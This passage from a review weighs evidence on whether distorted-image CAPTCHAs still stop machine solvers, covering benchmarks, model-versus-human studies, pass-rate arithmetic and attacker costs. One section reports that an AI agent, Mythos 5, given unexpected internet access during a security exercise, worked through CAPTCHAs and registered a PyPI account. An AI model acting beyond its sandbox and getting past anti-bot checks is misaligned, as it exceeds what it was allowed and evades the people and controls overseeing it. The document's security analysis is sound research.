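The table gives the percentage of pictures that each of four models assigned to the correct category out of 16. The "trained" ResNet-50 was trained on all 19 training distortions. The other three models were not trained specifically on any of the 22 distortions. ViT-B8 is a vision transformer trained on about 14 million photographs, and the last column gives results for a CLIP model with a large vision transformer.

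| Distortion | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, trained | ViT-B8 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of icons (in the training set) | 19.7 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 76.2 |
| Halftone pattern (in the training set) | 40.4 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
| Coloured pattern (new) | 34.9 | 36.1 | 86.6 | 76.8 |
| Triangles of low contrast (new) | 15.2 | 22.1 | 89.3 | 70.6 |
| Photograph inside another picture (new) | 34.8 | 34.7 | 71.5 | 82.2 |

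An ordinary ResNet-50 usually failed on the grid of half-transparent icons, which resembles hCaptcha's overlays. An attacker in 2023 could have overcome the distortion by either training a model on it or using a stronger model, each of which raised accuracy to about 88%.

The ResNet-50 trained on 19 distortions averaged 31% accuracy on the three new ones, while the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 28%. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but training on 19 distortions clearly gave this kind of network little general resistance. ResNet-200, a much deeper network with the same training, averaged only 35%. When Stimberg and colleagues added the training distortions one at a time, accuracy on a new distortion jumped after certain additions rather than rising steadily. For example, adding shifted lines and adding overlaid text each improved accuracy on the coloured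 pattern.

ViT-B8 averaged 82% on the same three distortions without special training, which considerably weakens the case for rotating between distortions. In 2018, an attacker's network could barely recognise objects under a new distortion until it was retrained, but by 2023 a freely available model could often recognise them without retraining. Training on the 19 distortions further improved a vision transformer's results on the coloured pattern and the triangles, but not on the photograph inside another picture.

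Stimberg and colleagues also counted how often a model recognised a photograph under all three new distortions, since someone trying to get past a filter can try each distortion until one works. The trained ResNet-50 recognised 5.4% of the photographs under all three, and ViT-B8 recognised 61.9%. These scores would matter to a CAPTCHA designer only if the site could tell which distortion fools the visitor's solver on each picture. A site that chooses distortions at random should expect scores closer to the averages.

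The benchmark doesn't measure the human-machine gap, because nobody tested ordinary viewers. Stimberg and colleagues searched for the settings that most hurt one network's performance, then looked at 50 examples and rejected the settings if more than two were unrecognisable. People would probably do well on most of the pictures, but the researchers chose the distortions themselves, so they are not typical viewers.

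### Much larger training sets

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. The people gave 85,120 answers in a darkened laboratory, seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds and then choosing among 16 categories. The models included ordinary ImageNet networks, vision transformers, CLIP and several networks trained on far more photographs.

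Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million photographs, was the most accurate, averaging 82.9%. People scored between a large vision transformer trained on 14 million photographs (73.3%) and CLIP (70.8%). An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.9%.

The amount of training data made the biggest difference. A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million photographs scored 67.7%, almost 12 points more than an ordinary ResNet-50. In a statistical analysis of all 52 models, larger training sets predicted higher accuracy, but using a transformer had no clear effect by itself. A designer who tests only an ordinary ResNet-50 could therefore greatly overestimate the gap between people and machines, even if attackers never use a newer architecture.

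The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, including noise, low contrast, false colours, rotation and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. People did better on sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, blurred photographs and pictures whose shape and texture conflict. These five sets keep the object's overall shape but remove or contradict its fine surface detail, so they support the idea of building a CAPTCHA around shape. But models' performance on them also improved with more training data, so people's lead was already shrinking in 2021.

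Models that matched people's accuracy still failed on different pictures than people did. Noisy Student's error consistency with people was only 0.17, and CLIP's was 0.28. Most of the models failed on the same pictures, so a designer could look for pictures that people recognise and many models don't. The designer would need to retest those pictures regularly, because a newer model might recognise them.

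Training a network to resist one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. Networks trained on gradient noise became more sensitive to ordinary distortions, especially when the training was stronger. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. Stimberg and colleagues also found that such training reduced accuracy on their distortions. Gradient noise combined with an ordinary distortion might therefore be harder to counter than either alone, but neither group tested this.

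The main limit of the 2021 comparison is the viewing time. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and Geirhos and colleagues note that they might do better with longer. The best models had caught up with people under that time limit on most of these distortions, but the comparison didn't test them against people who had ten seconds to look, as a website visitor might.

### Objects behind masks and in unusual poses

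Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, placed circular masks at random over photographs, leaving 7% to 100% of each picture visible. Twenty-seven people each classified 896 pictures online, seeing each one for 200 milliseconds, and 24 models classified the same pictures. The vision-language models among them were image networks trained first with captions and then on ImageNet, and they score labels rather than answer in sentences.

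Several of these models beat people on heavily covered pictures. Image-only networks with less training data did much worse. They often answered "clock" or "bottle", perhaps because the circular masks look like parts of those objects. Tousi and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps a model infer the hidden parts. But the amount of data could explain much of the advantage, because an image-only network trained on over 100 million pictures also beat people.

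Hiding random parts of a photograph is therefore a poor choice for a CAPTCHA unless people gain a lot from extra time. They might, as they do with minimal recognizable images, but Tousi and colleagues didn't test longer viewing.

In an experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, people were much better than five image networks at recognizing objects in unusual poses, but this lead almost disappeared when people saw each object for only 40 milliseconds.

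SWAG, the best of the five image networks, had trained on 3.6 billion photographs but still scored only 70.1% on objects in unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of 2021 because most of the earlier distortions changed small details throughout a picture, such as its colours or texture, while turning an object in space changes the whole arrangement of its visible parts. Training on tilted photographs helps a network recognise tilted objects, but it doesn't prepare it for an object seen from below or behind.

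The vision-language models varied widely. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6%, nearly as high as Gemini 1.5 Flash and people with unlimited time. GPT-4o scored 84.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, below the average image network. Gemini may have done well because it could compare the picture with both suggested labels before answering, as people could. But SigLIP, a CLIP-style model that only measures how well each label fits the picture, scored 84.0%, so this kind of reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Gemini may also have trained on more suitable pictures.

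All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Unusual poses would have looked like an excellent CAPTCHA to a designer who tested only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though another model available at the time could already pass it.

### Outlines in fragments, and the newest models

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested people and models on objects whose outlines were broken into fragments, varying how much of the outline remained. The fifty people recognised the objects accurately even when little of the outline was left, while most of the more than 1,000 models did barely better than guessing.

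People did better when the fragments were short strokes that showed the direction of the outline than when the fragments had no direction. Models that also did better with strokes were more accurate than other models, and the benefit from strokes grew with the amount of training data. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that a model may be able to learn to join up fragments if it is trained on enough pictures. A CAPTCHA based on fragments would start with a large gap between human and machine accuracy, but the gap might shrink as training sets grow. An attacker could also make fragmented outlines from ordinary photographs and train on them directly.

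No published study seems to compare people with the leading models of late 2026 at recognising objects in distorted photographs. *DistortBench* includes a fairly recent model, but it tests whether models can name the distortion, and a model can recognise a bus without identifying whether the picture is blurred or compressed.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared models released between 2017 and 2025 on 200 undistorted everyday scenes and film stills. The most recent, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost no errors in detecting or recognising the important objects in each scene. If such a model fails on a distorted picture, a designer can therefore be fairly sure that the distortion caused the failure. The designer would still need to try filtering the picture and fine-tuning a model on similar ones.

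The table below covers the main kinds of distortion. A gap between people and machines is "closed" if at least one solver has matched or beaten people, often when people had only a brief look. The gap could reopen if people had longer, so the last column gives the viewing time where it matters.

| Distortion | State of the gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, low contrast, tilting | Closed by training and by scale | Specialist networks in 2018 and large models in 2021 beat people who had 200 milliseconds |
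| Blur | Closed by training | Specialists beat people in 2018, but models without that training still trailed in 2021; people had 200 milliseconds in both tests |
| Shuffled blocks | Closed by training | With 20-pixel blocks, a trained ResNet-50 scored 85% and people 33% |
| Geometric shapes laid over the picture | Closed by scale | The best models did far better than people who had 2.5 seconds; dense masks on small pictures remain untested on people |
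| Random parts hidden by circles | Closed by scale | Several models beat people who had 200 milliseconds |
| Words or objects hidden in a larger scene | Closed by filtering in some tests | Shrinking raised models' scores to between 91% and 100% in one test, but people kept a lead in another |
| Objects in unusual poses | Closed by some vision-language models | Gemini 1.5 came close to people with unlimited time, while large image networks did not |
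| Sketches, edge drawings and silhouettes | Open in 2021, but narrowing | People led after 200 milliseconds; models with more training data did better |
| Fragmented outlines | Open in 2025 | Most of over 1,000 models were close to guessing; direct training on the puzzle could change this |
| Mooney images | Untested at equal difficulty | Fine-tuned detectors scored 25% to 32%, but on harder images than people saw |
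| Noise computed from gradients | Untested against large vision-language models | It fools the models used to compute it and some similar ones |

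## Judging whether the gap can still support a CAPTCHA

Researchers usually report the human-machine gap for single pictures, but a website passes or fails a visitor on a whole puzzle. The puzzle may include nine pictures, allow a mistake or offer another try, and these rules can determine whether a given gap is large enough for a useful CAPTCHA.

### From one picture to a whole puzzle

Suppose a person judges each picture correctly 97% of the time and a solver 80% of the time. If $p$ is the accuracy per picture and mistakes are independent, the chances of getting all $n$ pictures right and of making at most one mistake are:

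$$P_{\text{strict}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{one mistake}} = p^n + n(1-p)\,p^{n-1}$$

The probability of passing at least once in $t$ tries is $1-(1-P)^t$, where $P$ is the pass rate for a single puzzle. The table shows the resulting percentage pass rates for nine pictures.

| Rule | Person | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| All nine right | 76 | 13 |
| One mistake allowed | 97 | 44 |
| All nine right, up to three tries | 99 | 35 |
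| One mistake allowed, up to three tries | Over 99.9 | 82 |

The strict rule stops most of the solver's attempts but turns away almost a quarter of people. Forgiving one mistake lets nearly everyone through but more than triples the solver's pass rate. Allowing three strict tries lets people through more often and the solver less often than allowing one lenient try, although a visitor who needs all three has to judge 27 pictures. The limit of three works only if the site can recognise a returning solver. If the solver can pose as a new visitor and get ten strict tries, it passes at least once 76% of the time.

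Mistakes are rarely independent, which usually helps the solver. Suppose its 80% accuracy is an average of 98% on half the puzzles, perhaps those that ask for buses, and 62% on the other half. It then passes 42% of strict puzzles instead of 13%, and nearly all the puzzles it passes are bus puzzles. A designer should therefore measure pass rates on whole puzzles and use the formulas only for rough planning.

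Asirra, a CAPTCHA from Microsoft Research, shows how quickly small improvements per picture add up. It gave visitors 12 photographs of cats and dogs from an animal adoption site and asked them to select the cats. In *Asirra*, Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) reported that people could solve it 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds, and expected computers to have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance. Random guessing would succeed once in 4,096 attempts, so that estimate presumably relied on safeguards beyond the pictures.

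A year later, *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) presented a classifier that used colour and texture to tell cats from dogs with 82.7% accuracy. The strict formula gives a pass rate of 10.2% on 12 pictures, very close to the 10.3% that Golle reports. The earlier estimate for a machine-vision attack was 0.2%, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy per picture, so a gain of 23 points per picture made the solver about 50 times as successful. Golle also found that Asirra's partial-credit scheme weakened it. If a site simply forgave one mistake in 12, the same classifier would pass 36% of the time.

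Small error rates on single pictures compound for people too. Their pass rate of 99.6% on 12 photographs means they judged about 99.97% of the single pictures correctly. A distortion that lowered this to 97% would look harmless in a test of single pictures, but only 69% of people would pass the puzzle.

### What has happened to tests in use

Programs now pass the picture puzzles of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 about as easily as people do. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Andreas Plesner and colleagues, 2024) reports that a solver built on the object detector YOLO solved 100% of the puzzles, compared with about 70% for earlier attacks. The solver and people had to complete a similar number of puzzles to pass. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports breaking reCAPTCHA at no cost and without training on its puzzles.

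Programs often do better than people on other tests too. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, people's average solving times ranged from 3.6 to 42.7 seconds, depending on the type of CAPTCHA. People read distorted text with 50% to 84% accuracy, while published bots scored between 85% and 100% across the types compared, mostly above 96%. The bots were also clearly faster on every type except reCAPTCHA's pictures, which took bots 17.5 seconds and people 18, or 22 in a more natural setting. The bots' scores come from separate publications, so bots and people didn't always face the same puzzles, but the comparison gives little reason to think people are ahead.

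### Two conflicting reports from 2026

In September 2026, reports seemed to conflict on how well AI models could solve CAPTCHA-like puzzles. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had cleared all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs. He also describes a Claude model getting stuck on a simple picture puzzle, and finds it hard to know what to believe.

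The Claude episode comes from an investigation by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. During a security exercise, its model Mythos 5 unexpectedly had internet access and tried to register an account with PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026), hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages deal with CAPTCHAs. The model repeatedly went over the same images without deciding which shape didn't match the others, and at one point the puzzle expired. It also had trouble recognising that a CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

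Mythos 5 eventually registered the account. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* attributes its success to speed, because the model had to move from one step to the next before a security token expired. Some of its earlier answers may therefore have been correct but too late. The puzzles clearly slowed the model down, but the transcript is weak evidence that it couldn't recognize what the pictures showed.

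Clearing the game is also hard to interpret. A solver that passed each level 98% of the time would get through all 48 without a mistake only 38% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was therefore either extremely reliable or, more likely, had several tries at some levels. A website's CAPTCHA is stricter, with a time limit and a server that may stop a visitor who keeps failing.

### Seeing the object and answering the puzzle

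A distortion can only stop a solver from seeing what a picture shows. A solver can also fail by miscounting, clicking in the wrong place or running out of time, and a designer who blames the distortion for those failures will overestimate its effect.

In *Reasoning under Vision*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2025) present CAPTCHA-X, a benchmark of 1,839 puzzles of seven types collected from real websites. Models had to give the coordinates of each click, and an answer counted as correct only if every click landed inside the right area and in the right order. When the ten models answered immediately, their average accuracy was 15.7%. Two scored zero on every type, while the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 60%.

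The models did somewhat better when asked to reason step by step first. Song and colleagues report a relative improvement of 38.75%, but their published scores rise on average from 15.7% to 20.1%, a relative improvement of about 28%. The models still made logical errors, misread grids and sometimes reasoned correctly but clicked in the wrong place.

They then built an agent that divides the work into stages, such as turning a grid into symbols, checking the reasoning and converting the answer into clicks. It averaged 83.9%, counting the better of two versions for each puzzle type. On hCaptcha puzzles, OpenAI's o3 alone scored 0% when it answered immediately and 28% with reasoning, but the version of the agent built on o3 scored 92%. On reCAPTCHA puzzles, the three scores were 2%, 11% and 69%. The extra stages may have corrected some misread pictures, but such large gains suggest that o3 could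 already recognise most of the objects.

*Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026), a study from Bern University of Applied Sciences, separates seeing from locating more directly. It tested models on three kinds of puzzle from sites that work without JavaScript, the code that web pages run in a visitor's browser. One asks the visitor to click the only ring with a gap. Another shows a round piece of a photograph that the visitor must turn until it fits its surroundings. The third asks for the squares that contain insects. The table shows the percentage of ten puzzles each solver got right. The conventional program uses image processing without a neural network.

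| Task | GPT-4o | Grok 4.20 without reasoning | Grok 4.20 with reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the open ring | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Give the angle of rotation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| Choose among eight rotated versions | 50 | 70 | 60 | 80 | Not tested |
| Pick the squares with insects | 80 | 10 | 90 | 100 | Not tested |

GPT-4o and Grok often described the right ring but gave a position that was off by about 100 pixels on average, and the limit was 30. In the insect puzzle, Grok without reasoning correctly placed an insect in the middle row on the left, then called that square number 5 instead of 4. With reasoning turned on, it made almost no such errors. All the models did better at rotation when they could choose from finished pictures instead of working out an angle.

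GPT-4o's pass rate on the insect puzzles was also lower than its accuracy on individual squares. It missed insects in only two of 90 squares, an accuracy of almost 98%, but failed two of the ten puzzles.

With ten puzzles per type, a score of 10% could reflect a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. GPT-4o is also an old model, which Fehrensen and Hubler used because newer OpenAI models no longer offered a setting they needed for repeatable results. The difference between Gemini and the others on the ring puzzle is still too large to be due to chance, and it shows that poor pointing was not a weakness of all vision-language models.

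By November 2026, the leading models had largely stopped misplacing clicks. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested them on 125 types of spatial puzzle, such as moving a sofa around a corner or working out what another person can see. People solved 94.1% and took 33 seconds on average. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. One author reviewed 380 failures by these three models and attributed 57.1% to misreading the picture, 35.5% to reasoning errors, 7.4% to missing a key moment in a sequence, and none to clicking somewhere other than intended.

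The models still made visual errors, mostly about depth. They misjudged size, distance, pose or which object was in front in 152 of the 380 failures. For example, a model asked to rank glasses by how much water they held put the nearest first because it looked largest. These puzzles don't hide objects under noise or patterns, so the results don't show that distorted pictures would stop the same models. Ding and colleagues describe conventional CAPTCHAs, including grids of pictures, as largely solved.

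Even the spatial gap may be narrower than 20 points. The models ran at a medium setting for reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra reached 83.2% at the highest setting on one version of each puzzle. The human score comes from three of the researchers, who had not helped to build the puzzles but are not typical visitors. Training also raised a small open model's score from 1.6% to 33.1%, using 55,000 solved examples that the puzzle programs had produced automatically. A real site needs a similar program to keep making new puzzles, and an attacker who has a copy can use it to make training data.

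The results also show why a site should mix puzzle types. GPT-6 Astra solved all three versions of 58.4% of the puzzle types, compared with the 41% expected if its failures were independent. It would therefore pass a test of three puzzles of one type more often than a test of three different types. People would pass either test about 84% of the time, but would need more than a minute and a half.

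### What the test costs people

A visitor who fails may try again, contact the site or leave, and a designer needs to know how often each happens. An online panel is a reasonable place to start. In *Easy Does It*, a study of Google's redesigned text CAPTCHA, Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues (2014) found that paid online workers read 97% of the new puzzles correctly, close to the 95.3% for real visitors. They also found that combining two kinds of distortion often had unpredictable effects, so a designer has to test the finished combination on people.

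People can pass a CAPTCHA and still find it unpleasant. In *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA v2 in real use at a university, 40% of participants found the picture version annoying, compared with under 10% for the checkbox-only version. First-year students were the slowest at solving reCAPTCHA and final-year students the fastest. If age or education makes a difference even among students, a test on students alone is weak evidence of how retired visitors would do.

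Distorted-image CAPTCHAs are hardest on people with poor sight. Someone with partial sight may not see the fine detail or contrast that other people use to recognize a distorted picture. A blind visitor can't solve a picture puzzle at all. Web pages normally provide a written description of a picture for software to read aloud, but here the description would give a bot the answer.

A site can offer a sound puzzle as an alternative to the picture. An attacker can then choose whichever is easier for a program, so strengthening the picture distortion adds no protection once the sound puzzle is easier. Removing the sound puzzle would improve security in theory, but it would shut out legitimate users who need it.

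### Paid solvers and the price of a pass

Attackers can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Fehrensen and Hubler mention such services, often called CAPTCHA farms, but exclude them from their study for ethical, legal and practical reasons. No distortion can stop these workers, because they can recognise any picture that ordinary visitors can.

Paid workers therefore limit how much a picture puzzle can cost an attacker. The average cost of one pass is the cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate. Suppose a worker earns $3 an hour. At 18 seconds per attempt and 81% accuracy, roughly the human results for reCAPTCHA's pictures, each pass costs about 1.9 cents. MI-CAPTCHA's two-target puzzle took people over 50 seconds, and almost a quarter of them failed it, so each pass would cost about 5.6 cents. The harder puzzle triples both the attacker's cost and the time an honest visitor spends on each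 pass.

Software is useful to an attacker only if it costs less than human workers or works faster. In 2025 the best general model was sometimes expensive. MBZUAI's *CAPTCHAs aren't just annoying, they're a reality check for AI agents* describes tests on Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of interactive puzzles. The best agent was also the most expensive, at about $66.40 for a full run. If the run covered the 225 puzzles that Song and colleagues list for the collection, each attempt cost about 30 cents, far more than a worker paid $3 an hour would cost per puzzle.

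That price is a poor guide to prices in late 2026. GPT-6 Astra used an average of only 319 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) per *TuringSpace* puzzle, while the much weaker Kimi K3 used 24,015. An attacker who faces only one type of picture doesn't need a general model, because a small detector trained for that type costs very little to run.

### Why services look beyond the picture

A picture puzzle shows the site only whether the answer was right, and a good solver or a paid worker can supply a right answer. Services therefore also check the visitor's behavior and device. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* lists mouse movement and click timing among the signals that mainstream CAPTCHAs use. Plesner and colleagues found evidence that reCAPTCHA v2 relies heavily on cookies and browsing history.

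These signals make up for specific weaknesses of the picture. A site that recognises a returning device can enforce a limit of three tries. It can also detect that one device has solved hundreds of puzzles in a day, even if a person solved them all. A visitor with a normal history may see no puzzle, which spares most people a difficult one.

This approach is older than the current models. Bursztein and colleagues explained in 2014 that Google did not rely on CAPTCHAs alone and could show an easier one when abuse would do little harm or when other evidence, such as a trusted network address, suggested a genuine user. In those cases, the puzzle was mainly there to make the visitor interact with the page. A picture that a solver can recognise may still be useful, because solving it produces movements and timings that the site can examine.

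Behaviour signals involve tracking people, and visitors who block tracking can look suspicious for that reason alone. The sites in the Bern study avoid JavaScript because many of their visitors turn it off to prevent tracking, so their CAPTCHAs depend entirely on the picture. That leaves them with almost no protection, since the conventional program solved each rotation puzzle in 0.006 seconds.

An agent that runs in a person's own browser is harder to classify. It may have that person's cookies and history, and the person may have asked it to book a ticket. The site can't tell from the picture or the device whether it should welcome the visit, so it has to decide which kinds of automation it wants to stop.

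### Whether image tests are finished

Strong evidence supports the view that image tests are finished. A detector solved all of reCAPTCHA v2's puzzles in 2024, and a classifier with no special training labelled 94% of hCaptcha's masked pictures correctly. Shrinking a picture revealed most of the hidden content in scenes like IllusionCAPTCHA's. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (2026) argues that vision-language models have weakened tests based on text or flat images, and proposes puzzles about viewpoint and mental rotation instead. GPT-6 Astra's results on similar tasks suggest that these puzzles may not stop machines for long either.

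The opposing view is that a CAPTCHA can be worth having even if programs can pass it, as long as each pass takes the attacker time or money. Mythos 5 spent most of a very long transcript on puzzles that a person would finish in under a minute. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes agents as brittle on puzzles that require reasoning, because a missed object or a wrong count can lead to a wrong click. The system it presents reduces such errors, so this difficulty is also shrinking.

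Services used to be able to keep attackers' costs up by changing the puzzle. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025) notes that a service can switch to a new type of puzzle at very low cost, while an attacker whose solver was trained on the old type has to start again. The same study presents Halligan, a solver based on a vision-language model that handles many types of puzzle, so attackers may no longer have to start again.

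The argument about costs is sound, but it applies to fewer sites than its supporters might hope. A puzzle that costs two cents to pass will stop a spammer for whom a fake account is worth a tenth of a cent, but not a scalper who can resell a concert ticket at a profit of $50. Between these extremes, a distortion is worth adding only if it makes each pass noticeably more expensive for the attacker than the undistorted puzzle does, and if the site loses less from the people it turns away than it would from the bots it stops.
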